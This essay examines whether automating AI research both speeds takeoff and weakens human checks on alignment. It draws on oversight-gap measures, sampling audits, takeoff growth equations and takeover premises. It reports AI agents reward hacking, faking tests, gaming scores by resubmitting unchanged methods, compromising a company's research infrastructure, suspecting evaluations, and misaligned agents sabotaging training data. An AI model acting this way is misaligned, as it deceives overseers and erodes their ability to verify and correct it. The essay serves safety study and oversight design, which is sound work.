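# Automated AI research as a shared cause of fast takeoff and weaker checks on alignment

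## What the claim says and the concepts behind it

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems are giving those systems a growing share of their research. This could speed up AI progress and also reduce the share of the work that people understand and check. If so, automating AI research increases the risk of both a very fast rise in what AI can do and an AI system with unintended aims that nobody has detected.

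AI research automation means using AI systems to do parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes an example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a group of agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor) work on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with other agents working in parallel and chose what to try next. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between a known floor and ceiling on performance. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the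 scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

A team could work this way every week. Each Monday, its leader would open an agent-written summary of experiments that agents had designed and run. She could stop there, read the code, or start on the 800 hours of logs, while the agents were ready for their next assignment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

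### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. This division roughly follows *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), for which Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work.

An idea might be a guess about why a model behaves oddly, or a technique that could raise its scores. Automating this stage means having an AI system propose ideas and rank them. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests), and in some cases beat human experts.

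Someone then has to design the experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. With automation, a researcher describes the test in ordinary language and an agent does the rest. Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and someone has to watch for failures and step in. Anthropic reports that when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of its training jobs, an engineer gave Claude the live incident with little explanation, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix.

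Analysis means working out whether the results support the idea and what to try next. Automating analysis affects human understanding more than automating coding does. A researcher who interprets the results of agent-written code still forms her own view of what happened, but if the agent also interprets the results, she receives only its conclusion.

Owen's interviewees all expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on coding and debugging, and to reach hypotheses and analysis later. Two years later, that is still roughly the pattern, though automation has spread further into other research work. OpenAI found that its researchers increased their use of agents in every category of research work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

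Some systems cover the whole sequence. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which comes up with ideas, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop with a 70% acceptance rate, held at a major machine learning conference. Matching good human research is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as useful as one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains.

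Automation also comes in degrees. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates the automation of each task from 0 to 5. At 2, AI "assists", which means a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, there is little or no human involvement. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment that came close to the top of this scale. People at 35 laboratories supplied hardware, budgets and topics, and left the coding, debugging and editing of papers to AI agents.

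*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the definition of "leads" does not require understanding, so a person who leads a task can approve a result she could not explain. The degree of automation therefore differs from the human-legible share, which is the fraction of research output that people have read and understood well enough to judge. A patient team could let agents lead every task and still read everything. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It accepts that a team could do this in principle, but expects that in practice there will be fewer results that people can follow and less time to review them, because automation speeds up the work and competition pushes companies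 to move fast.

### Takeoff, misalignment and verification

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level at research to far above it, and a fast takeoff lasts about a year or less. Any cut-off is a little arbitrary, but this one matches *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which gives "within 1 year" as an example of rapid improvement to catastrophic capabilities. These are capabilities sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

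The part of the claim about speed goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each could build a more capable successor and human intelligence would fall far behind. He also hinted at the part about weaker checks on alignment when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A modern variant of his argument is the software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made software improvements alone accelerate AI progress, with a fixed stock of chips.

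Present systems fall well short of Good's machine, and describing how much they speed up AI research takes two measures. Labour uplift is how many times more a researcher produces with AI than without it. The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by an earlier rate. A researcher who uses AI to prepare four times as many experiments has a labour uplift of four, but if those experiments all have to wait for the same scarce chips or the same colleague's approval, the acceleration factor may be barely above one. The chips or the colleague would then be the rate-limiting input, the one whose supply limits the speed of the whole process.

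Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A mild and already familiar form is reward hacking, in which a system learns to satisfy the measure of success while neglecting its purpose, for instance by faking the tests that its code should pass. A takeover would require more ambitious aims that human control would obstruct. Such aims might emerge by accident during training, or a malicious person might instill them.

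Alignment verification means establishing whether a system's aims and behaviour are the intended ones. It involves both testing the finished model and knowing how it was made. Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand thoroughly how they train a system, design its safeguards and run the experiments that assess its risks. All of this is research, so agents can take it over like any other research.

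### The takeover scenario

In a takeover, AI systems gain control that people cannot win back. This scenario requires three premises to be true. First, takeoff is fast. Second, the resulting system is misaligned, and nobody has established this. Third, the human response fails because developers and governments act too late, wrongly, or not at all.

The scenario requires all of these. A slow takeoff would give people years to find and fix problems. Developers who know that a system is misaligned can retrain it, restrict it or decline to use it. An effective response, such as a timely shutdown, would contain even a misaligned system that every check had missed. The response could fail if safety measures and governance fall behind rapidly changing capabilities, which Clymer and colleagues call "adaptation lag". They noted in April 2025 that the American and British government institutes assessed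 models only before external release and had no mechanism for tracking models that companies were using internally.

A story that needs three premises to be true can't be more probable than the least probable of them, so it deserves some suspicion, however vivid it is. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed widely about how likely such extreme outcomes are, but Toner and colleagues report a broad consensus that an explosive acceleration is possible and warrants preparation now. AI could also do great harm in other ways, including slow ones, but the argument about a shared cause concerns this one.

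### Oversight demand, capacity and gap

"Oversight" is a more precise term than "checking" for what people might stop doing. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it to get the desired outputs, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. A person who studies the logs a year later may understand the process but has no control over it. A manager who approves code she has not read has formal control, but it is not informed. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. This matters for a much-cited 2024 demand from a group of international scientists that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, because companies could technically comply by having someone click "approve" without understanding the change.

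Chan and colleagues then separate three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which covers expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus the oversight that actually takes place.

The gap depends on how much checking the staff do, not on how much they could do. Suppose that a team's agents produce 100 experiments a week that need checking. The staff could check 60, but a release is near and they check 40, so the gap is 100 minus 40, or 60 experiments. Hiring more reviewers would raise the team's capacity, but it would shrink the gap only if the team then checked more experiments. A company can therefore have excellent tools and still have a large gap, because it finds oversight too expensive or neglects it.

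Counting experiments is a simplification, because demand for oversight also rises when the work contains more errors or when each decision carries higher stakes. People disagree about how much oversight is worthwhile, so Chan and colleagues discuss changes in demand without specifying its absolute level. Automation can widen the gap, because agents produce more work to review, or narrow it, because they can also do some of the reviewing. Bodkin and colleagues expect that there will be too much AI output for humans to review long before the output becomes too difficult for them to review.

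### One cause behind two premises

The claim is that AI research automation is a shared driver, one cause that changes the probability of two or more outcomes at once. Here the outcomes are fast takeoff and failed alignment verification, and coupling is the degree to which they become likelier together because of the automation. A drought is also a shared driver, because it dries out a forest and drains the reservoir that fire crews depend on. Someone who estimated the chance of a large fire and the chance of an empty reservoir separately, then multiplied the two, would get too low a figure for both happening in the same summer.

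Clymer and colleagues described weaker oversight and rapid capability gains as two interrelated kinds of risk from automated research. Toner and colleagues later added that both risks grow with the degree of automation, which is close to saying that they share a cause.

Automated AI research could both speed up takeoff and weaken checks on alignment. This differs from the simpler claim that a fast takeoff leaves nobody time to check anything. Speed does have that effect, but only once a takeoff is under way. With a shared cause, a company's understanding of its own systems can decline while progress is still slow, so it may already be unable to explain them when a takeoff begins. One effect can also occur without the other. Clymer and colleagues set separate thresholds for them because agents might automate most research inside a company without producing rapid improvement, if software alone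 doesn't yield easy gains.

The premise about misalignment has two parts, both of which the takeover scenario needs. The system must have bad aims, and its developers must not know about them. Developers can know that a system is misaligned, and bad behaviour, at least, sometimes comes to light. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it meant to release. A system may also have exactly the intended aims even though nobody has shown that it does.

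Automation most directly affects what people know about the research. If an agent writes experiment code in a person's place, there may be no person who has read the code, though writing it does not give the agent bad aims.

It could affect the aims too, once AI systems help to train their successors. At the Georgetown workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments, the simulated tasks on which future models practise, which was far more than he could have made himself. Suppose that thirty of them contain a loophole that rewards cheating, and that nobody has read them all. The next model practises on them, learns to cheat a little, and then generates the environments for the model after it. This could happen without any system intending harm. Clymer and colleagues also consider a deliberate version, training sabotage,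 in which misaligned agents embed dangerous goals in the training data they produce. Either kind of flaw is hard to undo. Bodkin and colleagues note that once a flaw has reached a trained model, developers have to train again to remove it, and that they may be unable to detect it at all.

Anthropic says that the rare misalignment in present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also says that well-aligned models could instead find solutions to alignment that people have missed, and it counts this question among those it is least certain about. The claim that automated research worsens models' aims is therefore more speculative than the claim that it makes bad aims harder to notice. For aims to worsen, flaws would have to persist from one generation of models to the next, and people who are still checking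 would have another chance to catch them in each generation.

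## Why automation could speed research up and weaken checking

The argument that automated AI research could cause both fast takeoff and weaker checks on alignment has several causal steps. Most of them come from the ways Chan and colleagues think automation could widen the oversight gap.

### The argument in steps

1. AI systems take over more research tasks, so a company produces more experiments, code and decisions per day.
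2. Some of this output improves AI systems, including the ones that do the research, and progress speeds up.
3. Any of the output could be wrong, so the demand for oversight rises with the volume.
4. People do less of the work themselves. They lose the ground-level knowledge of systems and code that helps them notice errors, and the company may employ fewer of them.
5. Agents use methods that people find less familiar, such as new mathematics, so each check takes longer or catches less.
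6. Faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Approving the next model could mean approving a much larger jump in capabilities than it does today, with less time to think about it.
7. The oversight gap therefore widens while progress is speeding up, and a misaligned system is more likely to go unnoticed.

Some of these links are stronger than others. Automation will almost certainly increase the volume of research if it works at all, but whether that speeds up progress much depends on the rate-limiting inputs. The loss of hands-on knowledge has some experimental support. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood its concepts less well and became worse at reading and debugging code. The link about unfamiliar methods is mostly a prediction. In *Automated alignment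 is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect agents' errors to become harder to catch, but accept that many are still relatively easy to catch.

The argument can hold even if one or two of its steps are wrong. If the number of careful checkers stays fixed, growth in research output will be enough to widen the gap between what is produced and what is checked. But the argument does depend on checking growing more slowly than output, and there are several reasons why it might not.

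### How automation could make checking easier

Chan and colleagues also list ways automation could narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write code or run experiments themselves have more time to review that work. Agents leave extensive logs, written reasoning and records of their internal activity, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's. A company can monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical with human employees, few of whom would tolerate it. AI systems could also speed up the development of oversight tools, or do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people. They may eventually make fewer errors than people, too.

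Each of these could fail to help. Researchers might spend the time they save on making models more capable, which would raise the demand for oversight again. A complete log is only useful if someone or something examines it. Agents with a lower error rate than people could still make more mistakes in total. If they make half as many mistakes per experiment but run ten times as many experiments, they will make five times as many mistakes. Agents could also have a higher error rate than people, because of reward hacking or because an attacker has tampered with their training data.

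In the earlier example, the team's agents produced 100 experiments a week that needed checking, and its staff checked 40. If output triples to 300 and the staff still check 40, the number left unchecked grows from 60 to 260. But if AI reviewers properly check 220 and the staff, freed from coding, check another 60, it falls to 20. That improvement depends mostly on whether the AI reviewers check the experiments properly.

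Automation could also reduce oversight in a way that better tools wouldn't fix. If a company needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people could end up deciding which dangerous capabilities to develop, with few colleagues able to object.

### A thousand readers for one agent

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026), a position paper, is the best-known attempt to quantify the volume problem. It argues that automated research produces too much output for people to oversee without heavy summarising, that it amplifies itself because better AI systems do better AI research, and that it speeds up capabilities work more than alignment work.

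To support the claim about volume, Lermen imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second. A token, the unit of text a language model reads and writes, is roughly a word. Together the agents produce about 860 billion tokens a day, which he rounds to 10¹². He compares this with what 1,000 researchers could read if they did nothing else for 40 hours a week, at 250 words a minute. Each would read 600,000 words a week, so the group would average about 86 million words a day over seven days, or roughly 10⁸.

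The agents therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read. On these figures, keeping up with a single agent takes a thousand full-time readers. If the number of agents also grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, which Lermen assumes doubles every seven months, the ratio reaches about a million to one by September 2030.

The arithmetic is right, but 1,000 tokens a second is a high figure. It comes from a demonstration of how fast new chips could run one model. Working agents also spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish. Lermen expects companies to give the idle computing power to other agents, so his 10,000 is the number of agents writing at any given moment.

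A real project gives a lower rate. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions, without active human intervention. The resulting 100,000-line compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system. Over two weeks the agents produced about 140 million tokens, an average of 7 tokens a second per agent. Ten thousand agents working at that pace would together produce text about 70 times as fast as Lermen's readers could read it. This is far less than 10,000 to one, but the readers still couldn't keep up.

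### Which tokens need reading

However, nobody needs to read everything the agents write. Most of those 140 million tokens were reasoning, failed attempts and messages to software tools. At about ten words a line, the finished compiler is a million words long, less than 1% of the total. Ten thousand equally productive agents would finish about 45 million words of code a day, and Lermen's readers can read 86 million.

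That comparison overestimates how fast people can check code, because 250 words a minute means 1,500 lines an hour, which is skimming. At a tenth of that speed, they would cover about a fifth of the finished code. So the shortfall could be closer to a factor of five than of 10,000, if people only have to check finished work.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, monitored 1,601 runs by AI agents doing alignment research and found cheating in 2.4% of them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would give it a better score. The method's code could look innocent because this kind of cheating is visible only in the history of submissions, but a simple program can search that history for identical submissions.

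Checking a random sample of the work is another way to reduce how much people must read. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without AI help. If a share *p* of all pieces would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding a failure takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if 5% would. Sampling can therefore show when a company no longer understands much of its own research, but it is a poor way to find rare flaws. By the same formula, finding a flaw that affects one piece in 10,000 would take about 46,000 random audits. Auditors would need fewer if they had clues about where to look, but a careful saboteur would try not to leave any.

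Summaries could cover all the work, but people would have to trust whoever writes them. On Lermen's figures, an AI overseer would have to condense every 10,000 words to a single word before a person saw anything. Bowkis and colleagues see a similar problem with having an agent pick a few key papers for people to read, because people then have to trust its judgement about which papers matter. Clymer and colleagues say developers should rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence only if there is a compelling reason to trust those systems. Establishing that trust is part of alignment research, so summaries alone aren't enough to check that research.

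### Why nobody reads compiled machine code

One objection is that programmers already rely on large amounts of machine code that they rarely read. They write in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it. Perhaps people will come to rely on AI-written code in the same way, without reading it.

*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, argues that the comparison between language models and compilers fails because a compiler has to preserve a program's meaning, and a language model doesn't guarantee that. In one test, three leading models produced Python translations of a C function that adds one to a number. All three gave the same natural answer, without a warning that the two versions can behave differently when the result is too large for C to store.

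The engineer also describes a more ordinary failure. A user's program had crashed, and Claude confidently rewrote a function it took to be the cause. The program then ran without crashing but produced no output. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization.

Vando writes in *Nondeterminism's not the problem* that "programming languages have semantics; prompts don't." One can judge a compiler's output against the defined meaning of a line of C, but "Fix the crash" has no defined meaning to judge a model's output against. This is a better diagnosis than that of Trail of Bits, which puts much of the blame on a model's ability to give different answers to the same request, because a model that always gave the same wrong answer would be no safer.

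People may be able to stop reading the output when they can state exactly what they want and a reliable program can check that they got it. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language in which a language model fills in code and proofs to match an unambiguous specification and other software checks them, so programmers almost never need to read the result. In a much larger example from mathematics, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, agents produced about six billion tokens in a little under two weeks, which Lermen's thousand readers would need ten weeks to read. The finished proof had about 13 million lines. Nobody has to read them to know that the theorem holds, because the proof checker Lean accepted the proof and a second program confirmed that it proved the intended statement.

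Even compilers aren't fully trusted. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) explains that, for the most safety-critical aviation software, developers must do extra checks on any machine code they can't trace back to the original program.

Some AI research resembles these cases. For example, software can test whether a faster version of an existing calculation gives the same answers in less time. But nobody can write a specification for "this model has the aims we intended" that a program could check. The volume estimate is therefore most worrying for the work that alignment verification depends on.

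### Are capabilities easier to automate than alignment?

Lermen thinks automation will speed up capability research more than alignment research, mainly because capability research has clearer scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of real software problems, the best publicly reported model solved around 20% when the test came out in 2024. By early 2026, several models solved more than 85%. An agent working to improve a model's coding can try a change, check the score and try again.

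Alignment research has few scores like this. It is hard to define what it would mean for a system to accept correction or not to seek power, let alone to measure it. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model. Tools that read the model's internal activity found signs that it suspected a test in 29% of transcripts, though it said so in only about 1%. Agents can cheat on coding tests too, as reward hacking shows, but users soon find out if a model can't code.

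Bowkis and colleagues make a stronger version of the argument, which holds even if no agent attempts sabotage. It concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a more capable one, and combining many results into an overall judgement of safety. Suppose ten papers each suggest that the next model is safe. If all ten assume the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one.

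People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to notice. Training on human approval removes the errors that people spot but leaves the ones they miss. Agents built from the same model also tend to share blind spots. They can make errors that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to a model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment the experiment that does so could be the release of a dangerous system.

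The best reply I know of in this literature is that much alignment research is ordinary science.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only have to check whether a number went up. In normal science, such as biology, they judge whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and they have a good record of getting this right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can do little except think and argue, and their record is much weaker.

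Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, including experiments that induce a model to deceive or trace how it reaches an answer. Researchers can run these experiments at the speed of computers, with full access to the model's internals, and often with much less computing power than capability experiments need. Capability research also takes judgement about which experiments to run and what they mean, in addition to work on raising scores. A company that can't tell good research from bad will struggle to automate either alignment or capability research, so it has a commercial reason to get better at judging research.

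He also suggests using automated experiments to improve the methods for checking the conceptual part. For instance, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. A method that lets people get correct answers on a subject they can't judge themselves might also help with alignment. Some evidence already supports the optimistic view. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced all ten of the alignment failures they worked on, though these were failures that existing benchmarks could measure.

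Carlsmith doesn't think this removes the asymmetry. If a capability experiment fails, the company can try again, whereas a mistaken safety assessment might leave no second chance. In a discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he accepted that capability research may well be inherently easier to automate. The asymmetry looks weakest for everyday experiments and strongest for the final judgement that a system is safe. Automation could therefore produce a lot of good alignment research while that judgement still lags behind.

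### Three ways speed and verification could be related

In the scenario from the step-by-step argument, progress becomes dangerously fast and verification gets worse at the same time. But automation could also have two other results.

One possibility is that companies keep careful human review and it slows them down. Agents finish their work and wait for a person, so research moves only as fast as people can review it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which is about human review of AI output in general, argues that review becomes a formality once the volume persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle, and recommends limiting how much reaches them. An AI company that followed this advice would give up some speed. Fast takeoff would then be less likely overall. But if good review prevents a fast takeoff, any that does happen will probably come from a company that dropped it, and would be more dangerous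 for that reason.

Automation could also improve both research speed and checking. AI reviewers might catch more mistakes than people did, agents might make fewer serious errors, and verification might keep up with faster progress. Automation would then make fast takeoff more likely and failed verification less likely, so the link between them would be negative instead of positive.

Chan and colleagues propose several measurements that could help to tell these apart. Companies could track how researchers divide their time, how far they rely on AI in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems try to subvert research, and how many defects turn up in AI-made work under different levels of oversight. Alongside these, they could measure progress by how much less computing power it takes each year to reach the same performance. The results should look different in each case:

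| Relation | Pace of progress | Oversight | Serious defects that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both worsen together | Rises | Falls behind output | Increase |
| Kept review slows progress | Held back by waiting for reviewers, and jumps if the company cuts review | Keeps up while review remains | Stay low until the company cuts review |
| Automation improves both | Rises | Keeps up, with AI doing more of it | Decrease |

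Defect counts can mislead, because a company that stops looking for defects will also find fewer of them. Similarly, a rise in recorded subversion could mean worse agents or better detection. To get around this, Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counting how often the company's normal oversight catches it. If the catch rate stays steady as output grows and known defects fall, that would be good evidence that automation is improving both research speed and checking. Changes in review rules would also help show whether review slows research. If a company stopped requiring human approval for some kinds of work and its progress on them barely changed, then review had not been holding it back.

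Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures on productivity and on how often people step in to correct agents. According to Bodkin and colleagues, none of these figures measures whether staff understand the work. A researcher may step in because she read the code and found a mistake, or only because the program crashed, and the published rate includes both.

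## What takeoff models contain, and whether human review is in them

Whether careful human review would hold back automated research depends on how research effort turns into progress, which mathematical models of takeoff describe. The main published models cover only half of the claim about a shared cause. They show how automating research could speed up progress, but they have no separate quantity for human review, and none predicts whether the resulting systems have the aims their developers intended.

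### The equation behind most models

Most of these models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how new ideas drive growth. In the AI version, A is the level of software, meaning how much AI work a company can get out of a given stock of chips, and R is research effort. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what happens to the equation once AI does all the research. The derivation takes three lines:

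1. dA/dt = k · R^λ · A^(1−β)
2. R = C · A
3. (dA/dt) / A = k · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

The first line gives how fast software improves, where k is a constant. In the second, C is a fixed stock of chips, so software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting the second line into the first and dividing by A gives the third, which is the growth rate of software.

The exponent λ is at most one, and usually lower, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort speeds up progress by about 52%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research effort rises too.

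Growth accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1. With the figures above, r is 1.2. Each doubling of software then adds enough AI researchers to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the next doubling takes 7% less time. If β were 0.75 instead, r would be 0.8 and each doubling would take 11% longer than the last.

One can also read r as the number of times software doubles each time total research input to date doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, illustrate a value above 1 with world population. The population took about 660 years to grow from 400 to 800 million, 140 years to double again and 60 years to double once more, because a larger population had more people working out how to grow food.

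An r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. In the example where r is 1.2, software has to improve a thousandfold before the growth rate doubles. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore also consider how much research initially speeds up when AI takes it over and how far software is from its ultimate limits. From these and r, they estimate a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of recent progress into one year.

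The equation also favors AI by assuming that doubling the number of researchers always brings the same proportional gain, whether from 100 to 200 or from 10 million to 20 million. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because researchers can divide a problem into only so many useful pieces, though it still predicts that automated research will produce some kind of explosion.

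The other generous assumption is that improvements take effect immediately. In practice, a better training method only helps with the next round of research after the company has used it to train a model. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. When r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date in the equation. This result is known as a singularity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it literally. He shows that growth can't even head towards a singularity unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, though growth could still be faster than exponential without that.

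### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input over the same period. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses efficiency growth of about 2.5 times a year and growth in research staff of about 2.4 times a year, which gives an r of 1.07. He compares this with earlier estimates by Davidson and Houlden, by Ho and Whitfill (2025), and by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024):

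| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, with adjustments (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but four of the five ranges include values below 1. The ranges also depend heavily on adjustments. Tadepalli lists a range of 1 to 4 for Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), whereas Davidson and colleagues give 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limited computing power for experiments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, reports a similar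 conclusion from Erdil and colleagues' survey, that returns to software research may be high enough for runaway growth but the evidence isn't conclusive.

All these figures also come from years when people did nearly all the research and the supply of chips kept growing. They may not hold for AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips.

### Models that start from computing power

In *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson assumes that what an AI system can do depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. "Effective compute" is the product of spending on chips, chip quality and software quality. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of all tasks, including chip and software research, which makes effective compute grow faster.

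The speed of takeoff depends heavily on what Davidson called the FLOP gap, the difference between the effective compute at which AI starts to matter economically and the amount needed to automate everything. If the gap is small, AI goes quickly from doing a few tasks to doing all of them. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from readily doing 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

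Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) applies the same idea in a simulation of the whole economy. If full automation takes 10³⁶ operations of effective compute and the gap is six orders of magnitude, the automated share of tasks starts to rise at 10³⁰ operations, and at 10³³ AI can do half of the tasks it could not do at 10³⁰. An imaginary planner divides the economy's resources between consumption, chips, research and other investment to maximize the value of consumption over time.

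GATE's equation for software progress is much like Jones's, but uses money in place of research effort. Epoch AI chose this to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately, and because human labour should matter less as automation advances. A user who believes people will remain a bottleneck can lower the exponent on spending, which makes each extra dollar less effective. That would slow software progress in general, but the equation would still not include a limit on researchers' time.

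GATE users can also cap the size of training runs or tax chips. Its predictions depend on these settings, so the simulation gives a range of possible paths for output, investment and automation rather than a single takeoff forecast. Because one planner makes every decision, the simulation also has no rival companies that might drop review to get ahead.

### Models that start with AI doing all the research

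Eth and Davidson start from a later stage, assuming that AI can already do all AI research. They hold the stock of chips fixed and ask whether r is then above 1. Drawing on this work, Davidson and colleagues estimate a chance of about 50% that software improvements alone would sustain accelerating progress. They say that this figure leaves out human bottlenecks, such as regulation and cultural constraints, and that the true likelihood is lower. Quoting the 50% as a forecast therefore assumes that nobody deliberately slows the research down.

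*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the equation to a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive; better chips, for example, help software researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

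That result suggests an explosion may not depend on software alone. But the six years to a mathematical singularity include the slower growth at the start, so they aren't equivalent to a takeoff of a year or less.

### Models in which people still do some of the work

In the basic equation, enough weak researchers can match a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead divides research into tasks. Better AI can do a larger share of them, which he calls capability, and can do more work per chip on the tasks it already does, which he calls efficiency.

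A software intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit the pace of progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks, and the effective number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

Tadepalli measures capability by time horizon, a statistic from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The best models' horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

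He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. The capability condition held in 85% of them, the efficiency condition in 56%, and both together in 49%. He warns that the data are too noisy to treat 49% as the probability of an explosion. The simulations do show that an estimate based on only one condition would be too high. The speed at which AI gets cheaper to run was by far the largest source of uncertainty.

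Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also include human labour in their model. It combines with AI capabilities and computing power to improve algorithms, and better algorithms raise AI capabilities. For progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or chips, they calculate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reported gains among AI engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents and is rising.

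People could become the rate-limiting input in this model if agents learned to do only some parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. They don't mention checking, although it would enter the equation the same way.

### The AI Futures Model

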